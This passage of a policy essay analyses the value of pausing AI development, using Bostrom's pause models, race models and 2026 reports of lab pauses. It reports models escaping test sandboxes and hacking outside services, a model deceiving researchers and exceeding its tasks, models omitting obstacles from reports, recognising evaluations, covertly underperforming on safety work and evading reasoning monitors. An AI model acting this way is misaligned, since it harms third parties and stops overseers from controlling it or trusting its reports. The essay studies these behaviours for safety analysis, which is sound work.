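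If a pause has a fixed length, researchers can't shorten or extend it based on what they learn during it. In a further version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another 20%. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

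By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely and lowers the average to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. The developer then launches or keeps working, depending on the new estimate. Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from a distant final date. At each step of about 18 days, and for each possible set of beliefs about the risk, he compares the expected value of launching with that of waiting.

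Under this policy, the developer launches sooner if the system passes tests and later if it fails them. Suppose the system exists today and medium progress is 10% a year. According to Bostrom's results, the developer waits 1.6 years on average if the true starting risk is 1%, and 6.1 years if it is 99%. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years, with a 15.4% risk at launch. With tests, the average wait falls to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, to 16.9%. If medium progress is 5% a year, tests instead lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lower the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%.

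Tests raise the expected value of the outcome in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%, partly because they are infrequent. With 5% progress, researchers run the first test after about two months and the second after seven, but the fourth only after six years. Bostrom adds that real tests might be more useful than those in his model, because researchers could also learn from them what to work on next.

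These tests can expose a terrible system but are poor at distinguishing between decent ones. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time. A system with a 10% risk would pass a single test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would pass 80% of the time. If a developer initially thought a 10% risk and a 20% risk equally likely, three passes would make the 10% risk only about 1.4 times as likely as the 20% risk, although the difference between them is 800 million expected deaths. After a string of passes, the developer would know that the system was probably not a disaster, but not whether another year of work was worthwhile.

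### What OpenAI's pauses found

Nobody has a superintelligence to study, but OpenAI's reports on its most capable models give some idea of what developers learn from a system once they have it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, repeatedly halted work on those models in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model called Astra might reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

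OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the July incident, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

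OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code, cut off routes to the internet and extend its automatic monitoring. The monitoring had concentrated on what the company considered its riskiest work. It now covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Most of this is weak evidence for a windfall, because OpenAI could have isolated its test environments and monitored every run before July, without waiting for a more capable model.

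A test that OpenAI built from the incident is better evidence. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attempted this in 56% of simulated runs, and Astra never did. Researchers could hardly have designed this test before they had seen the problem in a real system. But the test compared two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pause.

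OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched software and tightened its network restrictions, and said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

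This is the clearest case of capable systems helping people find dangers quickly, since the agents discovered previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

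Even if these pauses had reduced risk as quickly as Bostrom's fastest phase, they would have been too short to change the risk from a superintelligence much. Eleven days at that rate would lower a risk of 50% to about 48%. That would still be well worth doing, because it would save 140 million lives in expectation, while fewer than two million people would die during the delay. But nobody measured the effect of OpenAI's pauses on any such risk, so we can't use them to confirm the 70% annual reduction that Bostrom assumes.

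Anthropic, a rival company, also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. In February, it had dropped a broader promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The release that OpenAI shelved

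Bostrom proposes pausing after a system is ready but before it is launched. The closest parallel is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done.

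In October, OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from that generation that also meets the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Terra stayed within scope more reliably than its predecessor and was more honest about obstacles. So the company was responding to each model's results, much as Bostrom's testing policy recommends, instead of waiting for a fixed time.

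OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety results that OpenAI published with the model. It performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra lacking.

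GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than the model that OpenAI shelved, since these results compare it only with GPT-6 Astra. It is also more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and keeping a more capable model equally well behaved may take progress in safety. But two months' work on a system that researchers could study directly did not produce a clear improvement in behavior over the previous release. If safety progress only keeps up with growing abilities, the risk does not fall, let alone by 70% a year.

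### Harm before launch

In Bostrom's models, the danger from the system itself comes all at once, at launch, so researchers can study it for months beforehand without risking a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident shows that a system can do damage while its makers are still testing it. The AI models broke out during a test of their hacking ability, and the test itself gave them the opportunity to cause harm.

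Testing was in one respect riskier than release. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's own rules already require safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, regardless of release plans. They also call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

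A hazard during the pause shortens the wait that is worthwhile. Let c be the yearly chance that the unlaunched system causes an existential catastrophe. If survival is all that counts, the stopping rule from the earlier models says that another month of study is worthwhile only while

g × p > c × (1 − p)

If the system exists today and the starting risk is 50%, p falls to about 35% by the end of the very fast phase. Continuing into the next phase is worthwhile only if c is below about 15% a year. By the end of the fast phase, p is 26%, and continuing is worthwhile only if c is below about 2% a year. So a system may be safe enough to study for four months but too dangerous to study for four years.

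Bostrom considers the related possibility that systems close to superintelligence make the world more dangerous through new weapons or war. In the scenario where the system exists now, medium progress is 5% and the starting risk is 20%, the best wait would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the yearly death rate doubled to 5% during the pause. He sees such dangers as a reason to keep the pause short. But when the danger comes from the unlaunched system itself, its makers can also switch it off.

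Switching the system off would remove most of the hazard but also stop the research that depends on running it. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem in August, when many kinds of research had to wait until it could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. A developer can reduce this conflict by building secure test environments before the system exists, which is a reason not to make the development phase as short as possible.

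### When a pass means little

The testing model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. But a system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. If the three riskiest of Bostrom's seven possible systems did this and always passed, a pass on the first test would raise the average risk slightly, from 40% to 41%, because the riskiest systems would pass at least as often as the safest.

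OpenAI's latest models show some signs of this problem. The company found that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared to recognise evaluations more often than GPT-6 Astra had. This makes it harder to interpret results such as Astra's perfect record in the test based on the Hugging Face incident, since the model may have either respected the restrictions or recognised the trap. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post reviewing the model's safety report, argues that OpenAI was wrong to treat some of the model's apparently better behaviour as good news when it might be a warning sign.

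Models can also hide their abilities. The publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports one case that OpenAI did notice, in which Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% on otherwise matched tasks. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the hope that a new system will speed up the work of making it safe.

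Researchers can sometimes look beyond a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra warned that models of this class could evade monitors that read this reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the danger might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was later better at evading the monitors in some tests.

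This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are secretly hostile, and OpenAI reports that Astra violates restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Bostrom's windfall depends on researchers being able to see what is wrong with the system they are studying. If more capable systems are harder to monitor, researchers could learn less from their first months with a superintelligence than they would expect from their experience with weaker models.

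### Pausing with a superintelligence

Bostrom says that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. OpenAI showed that a company can be willing, because it stopped profitable work when the results were bad. But its pauses lasted from days to about two months, and it decided for itself when to resume. It is much less clear whether a company would wait for years, which is the best choice in the models when the risk is very high, especially if a rival were close behind.

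The greatest difference is whether developers can recover from a failure. When OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems, people discovered it, and OpenAI stopped the models and rebuilt its defences. It survived these failures and learned a great deal from them. A superintelligence that escaped in the same way might be impossible to stop, so its makers could not count on learning from the escape. They would have to get containment right beforehand, using weaker systems, during the phase that Bostrom's joint calculation tends to shorten.

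## What changes when rivals will not wait

No rival launched a superintelligence while OpenAI was pausing in 2026. A developer that expects a rival to launch during its pause has a harder choice. Even if it cares only about humanity's survival, it can have reason to launch earlier than the world as a whole should.

### Three finishing times

In February 2006, members of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, debated whether a careful project would simply lose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarised the case for hurrying, in what he called a caricature, and Philip Goetz (2006), in *Why playing it safe is the most dangerous thing*, replied that this was what he had meant. The summary uses three lengths of time:

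- X is how long it takes to build an AI that is provably safe.
- Y is how long a dedicated maverick team takes to build an AI of unknown safety.
- Z is how long it takes people with bad aims to build a nasty one.

If Y is shorter than Z, and Z is shorter than X, it may be best to build the AI of unknown safety. According to the summary, a long period of peaceful study would be better in principle, but nobody would get one, because once the technology was close, people in power would pay for fast and unsafe work. Goetz stressed that their AI would be deliberately designed to bring about totalitarianism.

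Some illustrative numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose the hasty team has a 50% chance of a good outcome, the careful team 95% and the malicious rival 10%. Let q be the chance that the careful team finishes before the rival. Care is the better choice when

0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.50

which means when q is above about 47%. Changing one number at a time moves this threshold:

| Change | Care is better if q exceeds |
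|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Hasty team succeeds 20% of the time | 12% |
| Hasty team succeeds 80% of the time | 82% |
| Careful team succeeds 75% of the time | 62% |
| Rival succeeds 30% of the time | 31% |
| Rival succeeds 50% of the time | 0% |

The result depends most on the hasty team's own chance of success, and the SL4 argument included no evidence for that number. Its 50% came from the principle of indifference, a rule that gives equal probability to every possibility when one knows nothing about them. The probabilities then depend on how one lists the possibilities. A good outcome gets a half if the list is only good and bad, but a third if the list is an AI that helps people, one that harms them, and one that ignores them while using up what they need.

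The argument also rests on inconsistent assumptions about design. One is that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, which is why the hasty team gets even odds. The other is that malicious designers can reliably produce a totalitarian one. If bad designers can control the outcome that well, good designers probably can too, and the hasty team's odds then depend on how much work it has done.

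Yudkowsky thought an unplanned Singularity was almost certain to kill everyone. Goertzel objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that it might. If Yudkowsky was right, a team that rushed would do no better than its rival, so it would be better for the team to work carefully, however small its chance of finishing first.

A similar dispute broke out later over the Singularity Institute's insistence on provable safety. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that a 40% chance of achieving a design that is 40% safe (16% overall) is better than a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, since other people will build AI regardless. Someone at the Institute answered that a team content with a rough method would never think hard enough to find the flaws in its design, so its true chance would be close to zero, not 40%. This answer is plausible for a team that can't test anything before launch,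 but weaker for one that can learn from experiments.

Goetz had another argument, which could favor the hasty team even if its odds were worse overall. He suggested that people in desperate situations compare only the good outcomes of each choice, because they can always end their lives if things go badly. He used this to explain why poor people buy lottery tickets. Suppose careful work gives a 5% chance of a future worth 100 and a 95% chance of one worth −10, while haste gives a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of −100. The expected values are −4.5 for care and −40 for haste. Counting only the good outcomes gives 5 for care and 10 for haste, so Goetz's rule would choose haste. But people trapped under a hostile superintelligence might be unable to escape even by suicide, so replacing the −100 with zero is not justified.

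### How a rival shortens the wait

A project can also take some care without waiting for a proof. It can then treat the rival as a hazard that accumulates while it works, like the background risks in the earlier models. Let k be the yearly rate at which a rival might launch first, and r the chance that the rival's launch goes well. If survival is all that counts, and one ignores other dangers, the project should launch when its own risk p falls to

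p = k × (1 − r) / (g + k)

where g is again the rate of safety progress. Take a system with a 50% risk today, and let g be 10% a year. Without rivals, and with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 39 years. If k is 5% and r is 10%, the threshold is 30% and the best wait is about five years. If k is 20%, the threshold is 60%, so the project should launch at once. But if the project raised its opinion of the rival from r = 10% to r = 50%, the threshold would fall to 33% and it should keep working for another four years.

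Every project can reason this way about the others. Suppose two teams each give their own hurried AI a 50% chance of going well and the other's 10%. Each team then hurries because it thinks the world would be worse off if the other finished first, but their estimates can't both be right. If both hurried AIs have a 50% chance, the other team's is no worse for the world than one's own, and either team could work carefully in the hope of finishing first. So the case for rushing on the world's behalf depends on good evidence that the rival is less careful. A project should distrust its low opinion of a rival, because the rival probably thinks the same of it.

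### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most real projects also care who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such projects as n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

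A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

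s = µ / (e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that is unlikely to win has little reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

The next table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas with µ = 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

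| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry that the team just behind will win by taking fewer precautions. That team will be tempted to do so unless the leader has already made the race too dangerous to be worth winning. The leader's level of safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of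 causing a disaster.

More information can sometimes make the race safer. With two teams, half enmity and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone knows everything and 78% if each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can also make the race safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and half enmity, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

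The model leaves out a lot, since its teams choose their level of safety once, are equally hostile to each other, and can never detect a problem and stop. It supports claims about what makes a race worse, but its percentages should not be read as forecasts. The practical lesson is to reduce enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. An example is the promise in OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI does. That would remove a team from the race, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and a company that thinks it is the most careful will rarely decide that another project does.

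### When one mistaken project is enough

Projects can launch too soon even if they all want the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of altruistic agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Suppose ten projects could each launch a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

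*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winning bidder has offered more than anyone else thought the item was worth, so may well have paid too much. In the same way, the project that launches first is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

The 40% figure holds if the projects make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 5%. AI companies use many of the same methods, so the chance for ten such projects would probably be between 5% and 40%.

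Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone on their own judgment. In the example, requiring two projects to judge the system safe before launch would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 40% to 9%, and requiring six would cut it to about three in a million. But these requirements can also delay the launch of a safe system, and people go on dying during the delay. If the system is safe and each project has an even chance of recognising this, at least one of the ten will almost certainly approve it, but six or more will do so only 38% of the time.

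*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the paper it responds to concedes that history does not clearly support conformity. People who acted without general approval have done a great deal of good. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because humanity could recover from the mistakes of past mavericks and might not recover from a mistake with superintelligence.

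*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* questions whether sensible agents would fall under the unilateralist's curse at all, since agents who know they may be wrong will act more cautiously. Suppose a project thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and its test is right 95% of the time. A favourable result alone would put the chance of danger at 5%. If the project then learns that two others ran equally good tests and got bad results, it should put the chance at 95%. Projects can therefore protect themselves if they share results and believe each other. But a project in a race has reasons to do neither, because a rival's warning might be an attempt to slow it down.

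### Pausing only with a lead

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense for a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals. If it stops alone while they are close behind, they overtake it and a less careful company launches first. The change also fits the version of the race model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, where a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

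But if every company adopted the same rule, a company that was behind would never pause, since it would have no lead, and the leader would pause only if it were far ahead. Nobody would pause in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model. Each company would also judge the size of its own lead and have a commercial reason to call it small. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training that summer, even under the new policy.

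### Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want the means to slow down later and are not asking for a slowdown now.

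*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list, saved on 28 July, with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter were anonymous. Senior staff shared the worry, as the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. The total later passed 1,200.

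Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without losing too much ground to its rivals. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The companies' position may be more hopeful than that.

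Take two equally able companies. If both are careful, the first AI has a 90% chance of success. If one hurries, it finishes first, with a 50% chance. If both hurry, the chance is also 50% and each is equally likely to win. Using the values from *Racing to the Precipice*, each outcome is worth this much to a company:

| Enmity | Both careful | Only this company hurries | Only the other hurries | Both hurry |
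|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

With full enmity, each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so an agreement to be careful would need penalties to hold. With half enmity, a company does best by being careful if the other is careful, and by hurrying only if the other hurries. The remaining danger is that each fears the other will cheat, so good evidence of what the other is doing could be enough to keep both careful. With these made-up numbers, the change comes at an enmity of about 0.89, so the companies would have to dislike each other's success very much before they were in a real prisoner's dilemma.

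Unlike in the 2025 model of strategic pre-emption, the shared danger does not cancel out here, because each company raises it by hurrying. If a company thought haste added little risk, and gave a hurried AI an 85% chance of success instead of 50%, it would expect to gain by cheating at any enmity above about 0.11.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

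The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to work on alignment. A two-year delay would mean about 125 million extra deaths. By the simple count of lives used earlier, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 1.6 percentage points. If the risk started at 10%, research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would be enough, since it would bring the risk down to 8.1% in two years. Halving the risk in that time would require removing about 29% each year. So the delay could be worthwhile even if Amodei is too optimistic about what two years would achieve.

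His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators are meant to give wary companies the evidence they need. They would mainly check safety practices. This need not cause the harm that Armstrong and his colleagues attribute to information about capability, as long as the evaluators don't also tell each company how far ahead its rivals are. They cannot make a company slow down if it sees everyone else behaving well and still decides to race. Amodei accepts that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support.

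Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan, and that both Anthropic and xAI were still raising or seeking large sums from investors. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If Meta stayed out, the other companies would have to decide whether it was close enough behind them to matter.

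### Governments in the race

The US government can slow its own companies. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. But President Trump rejected a general slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a view that is close to full enmity in the race model.

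At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside auditors could give the companies some of the evidence they need about one another, but none of these measures limits how fast they develop AI.

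Amodei wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China during any slowdown. He supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models. His reasoning resembles Goetz's, with an authoritarian state in place of the malicious project. The restrictions would give the leading companies more time to be careful, but they may also increase hostility. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

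Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in late September that the two governments had agreed to talk. The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel falls far short of an agreement to slow down, but it could help each side learn about the other's accidents, which matters if both overestimate how safe their systems are.

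Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, in a second essay with the same title. As quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the danger that authoritarian states will develop AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

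Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view an international agreement is probably necessary. Bostrom's assumptions about safety research give this view some support. Even with the burst of rapid safety progress he assumes once a system is finished, a 50% risk falls only to 26% in 16 months. A country with a lead of a year or two could use all of it for safety work and still face a dangerous launch.

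Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. A pause now would use up part of the US lead before there is a superintelligence to study, when Bostrom expects each month of safety work to achieve the least. It is still a good bet if it makes an agreement much more likely, because an agreement could provide far more time than the lead does.

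Anthropic calls its answer to the race a "race to the top". Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works to some extent, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so pushes its rivals to go faster. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. In that position Anthropic would put less pressure on the leader, though by its own account it would also have less influence over how the first superintelligence turned out.

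## How a deadline changes which safety research is done

If neither companies nor governments will slow down, safety researchers face a deadline that they don't control and can't predict precisely. The deadline affects what they work on as well as how hard they work. Funders avoid research that would finish too late and favour research that gets results early, much as the Singularity Institute prioritised work on the critical path in 2000.

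A deadline can be a good reason to choose faster research. A patient with a week to live is right to refuse a treatment that takes a month to work. But the choice is rushed if the hurry itself makes success less likely. That happens when a funder treats a possible early date as certain, or accepts an easy result as if it were the one the world needs.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Research is serial if each step needs the result of the last, and parallel if people can do the steps at the same time. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, gave the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. If a project needs s years of serial work and w person-years of parallel work, then n people need about

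s + w / n

years to finish it. Suppose that building a superintelligence takes 2 years of serial work and 1,000 person-years of parallel work, while learning to make it safe takes 10 years and 100 person-years.

| Researchers on each project | Years to build it | Years to learn to make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 15 |
| 100 | 12 | 11 |
| 500 | 4 | 10.2 |

With 20 researchers on each project, safety is ready decades early. With 500, it is six years late, although both projects have grown equally.

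Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, applied this reasoning to the whole economy. He thought Friendly AI (FAI) would require a theory of how an AI can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, and perhaps a way to give it the right goals in the first place. Both problems would need insights that build on one another, whereas people could assemble an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and would get more help from raw computing power. Faster growth would therefore help unfriendly AI more. He would have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035. He wasn't proposing to slow the economy deliberately, but he wondered whether a good person should pass up chances to speed it up.

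Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, reached a similar view without relying on serial work. He supposed that unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and researchers complete 10 a year, while Friendly AI needs 2,000 and they complete one a year. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Researchers complete only about 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work in either case, but growth leaves less time for something else, such as a surge of interest in AI safety, to change the odds.

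Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's argument required five separate claims to be true, and he put the chance that all of them were at less than 1%. He also thought growth had much larger benefits, because it speeds up most things people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before AI arrived, he argued, and people at war are more likely to run a dangerous system. Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if you split one route to it into enough steps, but he said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not reject it.

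Katja Grace's *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013) argued that Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backwards. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then complete a chain of work that would otherwise have passed through several people, each starting out ignorant. This is right about growth that comes from higher productivity, but AI has grown since 2013 largely because companies have hired more people and bought more chips, which is the kind of growth that worried Yudkowsky.

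Another commenter pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians divide up work that looks serial. The distinction still matters to funders, because late money can pay for more people to speed up parallel work but can't do much for serial work that nobody has started.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord's 2014 analysis gives a reason to do some safety research late. People see distant dangers poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on.

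He lists four reasons to do other work early:

- A change of course does more good the sooner it happens.
- People and organisations that improve their skills early have longer to use them.
- Early work can increase the amount of labour available later, for example by drawing people into the field.
- Serial research needs time for all its stages.

Ord was least sure about serial research. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years. He thought that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent building the field might produce a hundred hours of later work. At the time, experts' median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so he recommended building up people, money and influence first and doing most of the technical work in later decades.

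One reader replied that a field needs actual research to attract researchers, and that trying things out teaches lessons that planning can't. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting early research that helps to set the course or win academic respect.

Events since then mostly support him on nearsightedness. In 2014 nobody had built a large language model, so a researcher who tried to make one particular AI design safe would probably have chosen the wrong design. But his advice changes as the deadline gets closer. If the field grows by 20% a year, recruiting one researcher now adds about 15 researchers in 15 years, but only about two and a half in five years. With five years left, there is less to gain from recruiting and more reason to do the technical work.

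### Fifteen years or four

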